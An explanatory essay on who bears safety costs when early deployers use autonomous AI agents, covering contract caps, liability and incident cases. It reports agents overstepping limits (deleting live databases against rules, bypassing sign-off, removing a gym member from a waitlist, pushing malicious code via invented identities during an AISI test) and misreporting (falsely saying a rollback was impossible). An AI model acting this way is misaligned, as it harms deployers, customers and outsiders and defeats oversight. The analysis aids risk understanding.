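# How early deployers of autonomous AI agents bear safety costs and pass them on

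## Who is involved when a firm deploys an AI agent, and what counts as a safety cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and acts through tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems, with little human supervision. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, while an agent can issue the refund itself. Firms now give agents authority over code, customer accounts and money, though nobody has long experience of how they go wrong in these jobs. When an agent goes wrong, the firm that chose it bears some of the damage, and the rest falls on its customers, its insurer, its suppliers or people who have never heard of the firm. The company that sold the agent may learn a good deal from the accident, but the next firm to buy it may learn only a little and the public may learn nothing.

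Researchers define "agent" differently. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for systems built on large language models that take plain-language instructions, form plans and act on the world with limited or no human oversight. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look at how much a system does between human interventions, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. That amount depends on how the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations or services, sets the system up, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two firms.

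Two of their cases show why the setting matters. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling a journalist that it loved him, but he could end the exchange by closing the window. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off on changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no such way to stop the harm.

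### The parties in one deployment

Suppose an eight-person firm sells appointment software to dental clinics. It gives a coding agent the password to its live database of clinic bookings so it can fix bugs overnight. One night the agent misreads a task and deletes a month of appointments. Eight kinds of parties have a stake in what happens next.

| Party | In the example | Its position |
|---|---|---|
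| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Shapes how the model behaves in every product built on it |
| Agent product maker | The company that turned the model into a coding agent | Sets the tools, default permissions and approval steps |
| Infrastructure provider | The cloud company that hosts the database | Controls access keys and backups, and so whether anyone can undo a deletion |
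| Deployer | The appointment-software firm | Chose the agent, the password and how closely to watch |
| Deployer's customers | The clinics | Have a contract with the deployer but no say over the agent |
| Strangers | Patients who arrive for appointments nobody can find | Have no contract with the deployer or its suppliers |
| Insurer | The company that sold the firm its cyber policy | Pays part of the loss if the policy's wording reaches it |
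| Later adopters | Other small firms considering the same agent | Lose nothing, and may learn something |

The model developer, the agent product maker and the infrastructure provider are all vendors, since each sells the agent or a part of it. One company can hold several roles, as Amazon did in the Kiro outage, when it was the agent product maker, infrastructure provider and deployer. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies develop the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model can affect thousands of deployers at once.

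Several parties share the blame for the missing appointments. The model misread the task, the product let it delete records without human approval, the cloud company kept the backup where the same password could reach it, and the firm handed over the password. The clinics might still have their bookings if any one of these had gone differently. A similar failure occurred in July 2025, when the coding agent of Replit, a software-building platform, deleted a company founder's live database.

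### Where a loss lands and who ends up paying

A safety cost here is the harm an agent does by acting wrongly, plus whatever people spend to prevent, contain and repair that harm. The subscription fee and the disappointment of buying a useless agent are not safety costs.

First-party loss is damage to the deployer's own data, systems, income or reputation, such as the days its engineers spend rebuilding the database and the income it loses when clinics cancel. Third-party loss is damage to anyone else, whether a customer or a stranger. Here, the clinics have idle dentists, and a patient has taken a morning off work for nothing. Trout and colleagues divide the insurance that firms need along nearly the same line, into cover for the policyholder's own operational losses and cover for legal liability when an injured party sues. Liability is narrower than third-party loss, because a patient who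 goes home and never makes a claim has still suffered a loss, but nobody is held liable for it.

The terms "first-party" and "third-party" describe who suffers a loss initially, but later payments can shift the cost to someone else. If the firm refunds the clinics, a third-party loss becomes the firm's own expense. If the cyber policy pays for the rebuilding, a first-party loss passes to the insurer, and through premiums to other policyholders.

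In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. A third party's loss is an externality to the extent that the deployer doesn't end up bearing it through a refund, a contract, a court ruling or a higher insurance premium. The patient's lost morning is almost certainly an externality, and the clinics' losses may be too, depending on the contracts they signed.

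Benefits can reach outsiders in the same way. An information externality is the benefit others get for free from seeing what happens to someone who tries a thing first. For example, a rival software firm reads about the deletion in the news, gives its own agent a password that lets it read the database but not change it, and perhaps avoids losing its customers' records.

So an early deployment can have two external effects of opposite sign, harm to others and lessons for others, and a firm looking only at its own accounts will weigh neither properly. Some invented numbers make the point easier to see. Over a year, let the agent be worth B = $50,000 to the firm before any accidents. Let the expected first-party loss be F = $20,000 and the expected third-party loss T = $40,000, of which a share s, one quarter, comes back to the firm through refunds and claims. And let other firms avoid L =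 $25,000 of losses if they find out what went wrong. Leaving the vendors and the insurer aside:

- The firm's gain is B − F − sT = 50,000 − 20,000 − 10,000 = $20,000.
- Everyone's gain together is B − F − T + L = 50,000 − 20,000 − 40,000 + 25,000 = $15,000.

On these figures, the firm deploys the agent and the world is slightly better off. If the firm keeps the accident quiet, L drops to zero and the joint total falls to minus $10,000, but the firm's own gain doesn't change. The deployment is therefore worthwhile overall only if the lesson gets out, and the firm has no reason in this calculation to care whether it does. The numbers could be chosen to give any answer, but whatever they are, L counts only if someone else can learn from the accident.

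A positive total also hides who is in it. The rival's safer password does nothing for the patient with the bad tooth.

### What makes a deployer early

The standard terms for early and late adopters come from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) sorted people by when they adopt something new. Rogers assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve and divided it at standard deviations from the average. The first 2.5% to adopt are the innovators, the next 13.5% the early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% the laggards. These divisions are a convention that works well enough for something like a new variety of seed, which a farmer either plants or does not. "Using AI" is much less clearly defined, as the figures for it show.

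By the US Census Bureau's measure, 25.0% of American business establishments use AI (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The overall share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function.

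The questionnaire's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when it began calling the technology "Super Intelligence" after an executive order, as Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The 25.0% figure probably comes from answers to that version, and it is hard to say whether the new name affected them. Under the previous wording, Willison's averages for use up to early October were 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% among those with one to four.

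Other surveys give quite different figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms were actively using AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Those figures come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which drew on 3,503 telephone interviews.

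The share of American businesses using AI is higher in payment records than in Census data. In September 2026, 55.9% of firms in the transaction sample of Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product, counting any payment during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this figure as more than half of all businesses, which is too broad.

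Agents are a smaller part of this, and the newest large survey shows a widening gap between large and smaller companies in scaling them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their employer was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents reported scaling coding agents, the kind in the dental example. These percentages are not shares of all businesses, because respondents were employees describing their own organisations, and over a third of the 1,719 worked at the billion-dollar firms.

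None of these surveys shows how much the agents are allowed to do unsupervised. The best evidence on that comes from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator, published as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the Financial Times, 80% of responding firms had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades in the coming year. The survey covered only about 100 firms, and its results are self-reported.

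Even so, the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide for sampling to explain, and it shows why the date a firm first adopts an agent is a poor test of whether it is an early deployer. A British bank that buys its first agent next month will be a latecomer on Rogers' scale, but if it lets that agent trade autonomously, it will be among the very first to do so.

An early deployer gives agents a task or a degree of authority before there is much experience of how they fail at it, while a later adopter starts once others have that experience. A dental-software firm would not be early if its agent only proposed changes for an engineer to approve, because many firms have already tried that. It would be earlier, and more exposed, if it gave the agent the password to its live database.

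An agent's authority is also related to who gets hurt. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents, however, included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. Because the incidents come from public reports, they show what can happen but not how often.

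The definition is imprecise because there is no clear threshold for "much" experience. Experience also becomes outdated. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. A firm whose vendor swaps in a new model may become an early deployer again without choosing to.

### Who gets to know what went wrong

Lessons from a failure can stop at three levels. At the first, they stay private to the firm that holds them. The dental-software firm knows what its agent did that night, but the agent's maker may hold records from thousands of such nights and be able to see a pattern that no single customer could. Even paying customers don't always get this private knowledge. In the British finance survey, 凤凰网 reports, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, and 81% relied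 mainly on the suppliers' assurances of safety.

Knowledge shared within an industry is available only to members of a group, such as banks that exchange warnings or insurers that pool claims data. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a similar shared database of AI agent incidents. Outsiders may benefit from such sharing through better products or lower premiums, without seeing the shared information.

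Findings about how agents fail, and how to prevent those failures, count as public safety knowledge if outsiders can obtain, check and apply them. Readers can easily obtain a headline about an agent that wiped a dental firm's bookings, but they can't check it against the logs, and they can't apply it without knowing which permission or backup would have prevented the loss.

Knowledge gained at one level can be used at a higher one if someone makes the effort. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project in American medicine, which used files that insurers already held on malpractice claims against anaesthetists to develop new safety measures for the whole specialty.

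Any deployment of an agent therefore raises the questions of who bears the losses when it fails, who learns from the failure, and what becomes public. The party that bears the losses may not be the one that learns. In the dental example, the clinics and their patients may bear a good part of the loss, while the agent product maker, which lost nothing that night, is best placed to learn from the failure.

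## When an agent damages the firm that deployed it

Much the same thing has happened to two small software businesses as to the invented dental-software firm. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. In April 2026, another coding agent, Cursor, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car-rental companies. Both firms got their data back. Both founders had complained in public, and each heard from a vendor's chief executive within days. Contracts usually entitle deployers to much less than these two firms received.

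### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an app by "vibe coding", or describing the software in plain language and leaving the programming to an agent. Replit made the agent product and also hosted the app and its database.

The agent deleted live data after nine days and more than 100 hours of this work, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings. The agent kept changing code anyway. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The commands reached live data because Replit at the time gave each app one database for both testing and real use.

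The agent next told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune reported. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. He also accused the agent of inventing data and reports, but according to NDTV that complaint was about how it had hidden bugs, not about the deletion.

Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Two days later Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called it unacceptable and promised a refund "for the trouble" and a postmortem. The costs and changes on each side came to this:

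| Party | Lost, paid or refunded | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer: SaaStr | Lost working time and, for a while, its data | Advised other firms to keep agents out of live databases |
| SaaStr's customers | No reported loss, as the app was still under construction | No reported change |
| Agent product maker and host: Replit | Promised a refund of unstated size and took the bad publicity | Separated test and live databases, made restoring easier and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan |
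| Model developer | No reported payment | No reported change |

The model developer hardly figured in the argument. SaaStr's account of the deletion doesn't name the company whose language model the agent ran on.

Replit made separate databases standard for all new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also gave the agent access to its documentation so that the agent could answer questions about rollbacks correctly. SaaStr was less satisfied on the code freeze, saying that no user could enforce one on Replit's platform and that a planning mode would only partly solve the problem.

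SaaStr asked whether the shared database was its own fault, and answered that it had never imagined development and production used the same one. Lemkin was arguably at fault for putting the details of over a thousand executives into an unfinished app and relying on written instructions to protect them. But Replit chose the shared database and was the only party that could separate development from production, and it was selling to people who could not be expected to know why sharing was dangerous.

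Lemkin wrote on 18 July that he would never trust Replit again. He later said he had vibe coded more than ten live applications, which people had used over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Four companies had a part in the second case. PocketOS was the deployer, Anysphere made the Cursor agent, Anthropic had developed the model inside it, Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. The fullest account of the deletion is by PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It happened in five steps:

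1. Cursor was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the software for testing, when it met a login credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
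4. It sent a single delete command to Railway. The token carried authority over everything in the account, the volume held live data, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. The newest one Crane could still use was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* also give 24 April. Reports that give 25 April mistake the day of the post for the day of the accident, as Leib (2026) did in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News.

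Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April, which a difference in time zones would explain. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane. The recovery came about two days after the deletion.

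Railway recovered all of the data, according to its employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware wrote that the restoration was "apparently in full", and Crane confirmed the restoration without listing what had been recovered. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still records "significant data loss", which was a fair description on the Saturday, and doesn't mention the recovery. PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently, though it lost a weekend to the incident.

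Its customers, car rental firms, also lost part of that weekend. On Saturday morning, they had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

| Party | Lost, paid or refunded | Changed afterwards |
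|---|---|---|
| Deployer: PocketOS | Spent two days on emergency work and consulted lawyers | Reworked its setup, which Crane later demonstrated on camera |
| PocketOS's customers: rental firms | Did emergency work by hand, with no reported refund | No reported change |
| Agent product maker: Anysphere | No reported payment or refund | No reported change in the week after the deletion |
| Model developer: Anthropic | No reported payment or refund | No reported change in the week after the deletion |
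| Host: Railway | Spent staff time on the recovery, with no reported refund | Delayed all deletions by 48 hours, protected attached backups in the same way and promised clearer token settings |

Crane gave no dollar figure for any of this. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway published its fixes.

Another Railway customer had less luck. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. If so, Railway might have been able to recover this customer's data too.

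The obvious difference is that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and got the chief executive involved. Two cases aren't enough to prove that publicity decided the outcome, and Railway may have done more for the earlier customer in private. Still, a small firm can't count on getting the chief executive's attention.

The rescue also created expectations that Railway did not meet. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same treatment after a command inside the database had erased its contents. The forum reply was that Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes, and this volume was intact, with only its data gone. The customer accepted the distinction but said the PocketOS announcement had arguably made Railway's protection sound broader than it was.

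### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blamed Railway above all. He objected that one command could destroy a live volume without confirmation, that every token had full powers, and that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. Railway conceded much of this by changing how deletion worked. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also had tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but admitted that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

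Both were partly right about the tokens. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the programming site The Daily WTF, walked through creating one and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment. A token limited to staging would have protected PocketOS's live database. But a token for changing domains on the live system could still have deleted live data, because Railway offered no way to limit a token to one kind of action.

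The Daily WTF was more sceptical about confirmations, because most cloud companies don't ask for them when a program sends a command with valid credentials, and having to type the volume's name would break the automated scripts that customers rely on. That objection is reasonable, but it hardly applies to a delay. Scripts would still work if a deletion took 48 hours to become final, and Railway already had such a delay for people who deleted volumes through its website.

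One argument for blaming PocketOS is that the token was in a file the agent could read. Another is that the firm had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF inferred from the three-month-old copy that the firm had once made independent backups and then stopped, which it considered a separate failure.

Crane accepted part of this. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he wrote, "We owned our mistake," and identified the mistake as keeping a live key on a company computer. But he compared the vendors to a carmaker whose airbags turn out not to exist, and asked whether a driver who has an accident is to blame for the missing airbags. The comparison fits the backups, which Railway sold as protection against data loss, but it fits the key less well because PocketOS could have kept such a powerful key away from the agent.

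Cursor's responsibility is harder to settle. Crane quoted its documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and listed earlier cases in which the agent had ignored users. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. The Daily WTF countered that if the danger was so well known, PocketOS should have watched the agent more closely. It added that Cursor asks for human approval before using outside tools unless the customer switches that off. But the agent bypassed Railway's connection built for agents and sent its command directly, so a rule about outside tools may not have applied. Crane didn't say in the post which approvals were switched on.

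Several security companies blame access controls. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane showed his rules file and session log, goes further, claiming that the model did not fail. Both companies sell products for controlling access or agents, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The evidence also contradicts ServiceNow's claim. Crane's rules prohibited guessing and running destructive commands unasked, but the agent did both. Better controls would have contained that failure, but it was still a failure of the model or of the product built around it.

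The agent's much-quoted "confession" is much weaker evidence of what went wrong than the session log. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and he treated the list as evidence of the cause. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the rules and conversation in its context, whether or not that explanation matches what caused the action.

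PocketOS, Railway and Anysphere could each have prevented the loss or made it trivial. Railway had the simplest remedy, since it already used delayed deletion elsewhere and extended it within days of the loss. PocketOS could also have cheaply kept a second backup with another company.

### What a contract does with the loss

Neither Replit nor Railway said a contract required it to help. If a host refused to help and the data was permanently lost, the deployer might make a claim. A small firm normally accepts a vendor's standard terms by ticking a box. The details vary, and large customers sign different versions, but standard terms for business software tend to put the same obstacles in the way of such a claim.

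The deployer would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise. A disclaimer of warranty, typically a clause providing the service "as is", removes most of the promises the deployer might point to. American law automatically reads some promises into a sale of goods, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but sellers can disclaim them in clear wording. Courts also disagree about whether online software counts as goods. A narrow promise often remains that the service will broadly match its documentation, with a repair or a partial refund as the remedy.

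Crane's airbag argument would face problems here. A specific statement about a product can amount to a warranty even if nobody uses the word. But contracts commonly state that the written terms are the whole agreement, which makes it harder to rely on a blog post or an advertisement. Saying that a guardrail "can stop" a command is also a weaker promise than saying that it will.

If the deployer proved a breach, it would then have to show that the contract lets it claim the kind of losses it suffered. Most vendors exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a breach because of the customer's particular circumstances. The distinction between these and direct losses goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to its maker, who needed it as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused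 the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft.

When a firm loses a database, the money it paid for the failed service is usually a direct loss. Profits lost when customers leave may be direct or consequential, depending on the facts and the court. The cost of recreating the data could also be classed either way, so vendors often exclude "loss of data" and "loss of profits" by name, and those two items may make up nearly the whole claim.

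A liability cap then limits whatever remains. Vendors commonly tie it to the fees the customer paid in the twelve months before the claim. The deployer recovers the smaller of two amounts:

recovery = min(D, C)

where D is the part of the loss that the contract lets it claim and C is the cap.

Suppose a deployer pays its host $500 a month and loses $500,000. The cap is 12 × $500 = $6,000. Even if every dollar of the loss counts, the deployer recovers at most $6,000, or 1.2%, and bears the other $494,000 itself unless it has insurance. If the exclusions leave only $2,000 of direct loss, it recovers $2,000, which is below the cap.

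A cap based on past fees lets new customers recover especially little. If the same deployer had signed up three months before the accident, it would have paid $1,500 and could recover at most 0.3% of the loss. About a week into his experiment, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in extra charges on a $25-a-month plan, plus more than $200 in a single day, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A cap based on those payments would have been somewhat over $800. Some contracts set a fixed minimum for the cap, but that is often small too.

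An indemnity usually doesn't help a firm whose own agent damages it, because an indemnity is a promise to cover the cost when an outsider makes a claim against the other party. The indemnity that AI vendors most often offer covers intellectual property claims, for example when a copyright owner sues a customer over text or code that a model produced. It doesn't cover the loss of the customer's own database. Customers often also indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from how they used the service.

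Contracts also give the customer duties, such as checking the agent's output, protecting passwords and keeping backups. If a deployer neglected them, the vendor can argue in its defence that the customer's own conduct caused the loss. PocketOS would have faced this argument over the token.

A deployer that uses a model through another company's product often has no contract with the model's developer, and so can't bring a contractual claim against it. The deployer could try to sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse such claims when the harm is purely financial. The product maker may have a contract with the developer, but that contract is likely to cap the developer's liability too. In that case, the developer bears very little of the cost.

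Courts do not enforce every such clause. Many American states don't let a company escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and some extend this to gross negligence. English law requires many limits in standard business terms to be reasonable. These rules help in extreme cases, but a business that accepted clear terms for a cheap service can't count on them. Challenging a $6,000 cap in court may also cost more than $6,000.

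### When it makes sense for the deployer to carry the loss

Low caps are sometimes fair. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many agent failures, that is the deployer. It decides which passwords the agent can reach and whether a second backup exists, and only it knows what its data is worth. A host charging $500 a month can't easily tell whether it is storing a hobby project or the booking records of a chain of car-rental firms.

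Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000. Spending $1,000 on backups and narrower permissions would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $1,000. A deployer that bears its own losses will spend the money, since doing so cuts its expected loss by $9,000. If the host had to repay every loss in full, the deployer would have much less reason to take these precautions, and the host would raise its prices for all customers, including careful ones.

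Vendors have another reason to insist on caps. A single defect in a widely used model could bankrupt a company that had promised full compensation to every deployer, and the deployers would then recover little.

The argument is weaker when only the vendor can fix the problem. Suppose the remaining 0.2% risk comes from instant deletion, which only the host can change, and the host has 1,000 such customers. Together, those customers can expect two accidents and $1 million of losses a year. A delay on deletions would prevent these losses and cost the host $200,000 to build, so it is worth building. But with a $6,000 liability cap, the host would pay only $12,000 for the two accidents, so its contracts give it almost no reason to build the delay.

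A vendor with no other reason to fix a danger may still do so to protect its reputation, as Railway seems to have done. It left instant deletion in place after the customer who lost a volume on 13 April described the danger on a public forum, but changed it within days of Crane's post. Cooper said the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up. Public pressure works best for deployers with a large audience or a dramatic story, and most have neither.

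The same problem is worse with the model itself. A deployer can limit what a disobedient agent is able to do, but it can't retrain the model to follow instructions. Lemkin gave eleven warnings, and Crane had written rules and one of the most expensive models on sale, but their agents still disobeyed. If instructions are unreliable, only the developer and the product maker can fix that, and under ordinary terms they pay a tiny part of the cost when instructions fail.

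Leaving the loss with the deployer also assumes that the deployer knows what risk it has taken on. Crane did not know that his domain token could delete a database, and Lemkin did not know that his test database was the live one. Both could perhaps have found out, but the vendors already knew and could easily have told every customer. Early deployers are at a particular disadvantage because they have few earlier accidents to learn from.

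A sensible contract would therefore divide losses by cause. The deployer would bear losses that ordinary backups and permissions would have prevented, and the vendor would bear a larger share when its product did something its documentation ruled out. Proving the cause would be difficult, as in the dispute over PocketOS, and the vendor often holds the logs that could be used to prove it.

Large buyers can negotiate partial protection. A company that spends millions a year with a vendor can ask for a liability cap of several times its annual fees, a separate and higher limit for lost data, access to logs after an accident, or notice before the vendor changes the model. Regulation also helps some buyers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have contracts under which technology suppliers help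 with an incident free or at a price set in advance. Crane, by contrast, was still waiting after 30 hours to hear whether recovery was possible.

A firm the size of PocketOS, paying a few hundred dollars a month, will rarely get a vendor to change its terms. It can still compare vendors on whether they let customers undo deletions, and keep a copy of its data somewhere the agent has no password for. If damages are capped at $6,000, that copy is likely to be worth far more to the firm than the right to sue.

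## When an agent harms customers and strangers

A firm whose agent deletes its database at least chose the agent and could have kept another copy of the data. Its customers rarely know which software handles their business, and strangers may never have heard of the firm. Strangers never agreed to the vendor's liability cap, so it doesn't bind them, but they also have no contract to sue on. How much customers and strangers recover depends on liability law and on whether they can find out who harmed them.

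### A customer with a screenshot

The usual starting point is a Canadian chatbot case that predates most commercial agents. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website replied that travellers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying an ordinary ticket. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the cheaper fare six days after the first purchase. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

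In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruled for Moffatt. Under the decision, a customer in this position has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of the site against another.

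The airline had to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The tribunal put the two tickets at $1,630.36 together, but the prices it lists come to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an adding mistake.)

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada's attempt to rely on its contract terms failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so a company that submits its terms might do better. The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case gives little idea of how much care would have been enough.

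Moffatt kept a screenshot, argued without a lawyer and waited fifteen months to recover a few hundred dollars. Any other passenger who got the same answer and gave up paid the higher fare.

### The person at the top of the waitlist

The next case involves someone whose only connection to the agent's user was that they went to the same gym. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the incident to 30 April 2026 and names the user as Andrew Bird, an Australian. Bird was a private user rather than a firm, but he was in the position of a deployer. His agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its user's accounts.

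Bird wanted places in popular gym classes. The agent got them months ahead of the normal booking window because the gym's booking software did not properly check what each member was allowed to do. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Bird then asked whether the agent could move him up a waitlist. It tried removing the person in first place and succeeded, which moved Bird from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

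Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described this as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. There is some reason to doubt the details. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent could bump other members off a waitlist, but did not say that it had. The claim that it had done so comes from a later report by ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster.

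If the story is right, several parties contributed to the incident. Andrew Kay of Illumio, a security company, told Information Age that the user's goal triggered it, the agent's autonomy accelerated it and the gym's broken authorisation was the vulnerability. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that any similar software could have done the same and that the newest models would usually refuse. Bird had not asked the agent to remove anyone, but he might have foreseen that he could hardly move up the queue without somebody else moving down.

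Bird had his agent email the software company about the flaw. The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve actions that might affect other people (ASD, 2026). It also advised online services to scan their software for such flaws. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so the advice about approval would have helped more here. Neither Bird nor Information Age mentions anyone telling the displaced member what had happened.

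### The software maintainer and other outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it was setting agents a cyber-security puzzle on a simulated network when one of them, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project outside the test. The agent used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

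AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, and acknowledges that the actions affected real people and organisations. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users whom the model had approached. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

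A near miss like this gives the maintainer almost nothing to claim for. A negligence claim requires damage, and the law seldom treats an afternoon spent fending off fake colleagues as damage, even though the maintainer lost that time because of someone else's test.

It is hard to decide who was at fault, because AISI had itself made the choices that a deployer makes. It had allowed internet access, had the developers' safety filters switched off, had no monitoring built to watch the runs live, and in some runs gave the agents a faulty task description. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear before then that a model with safety training needed that instruction.

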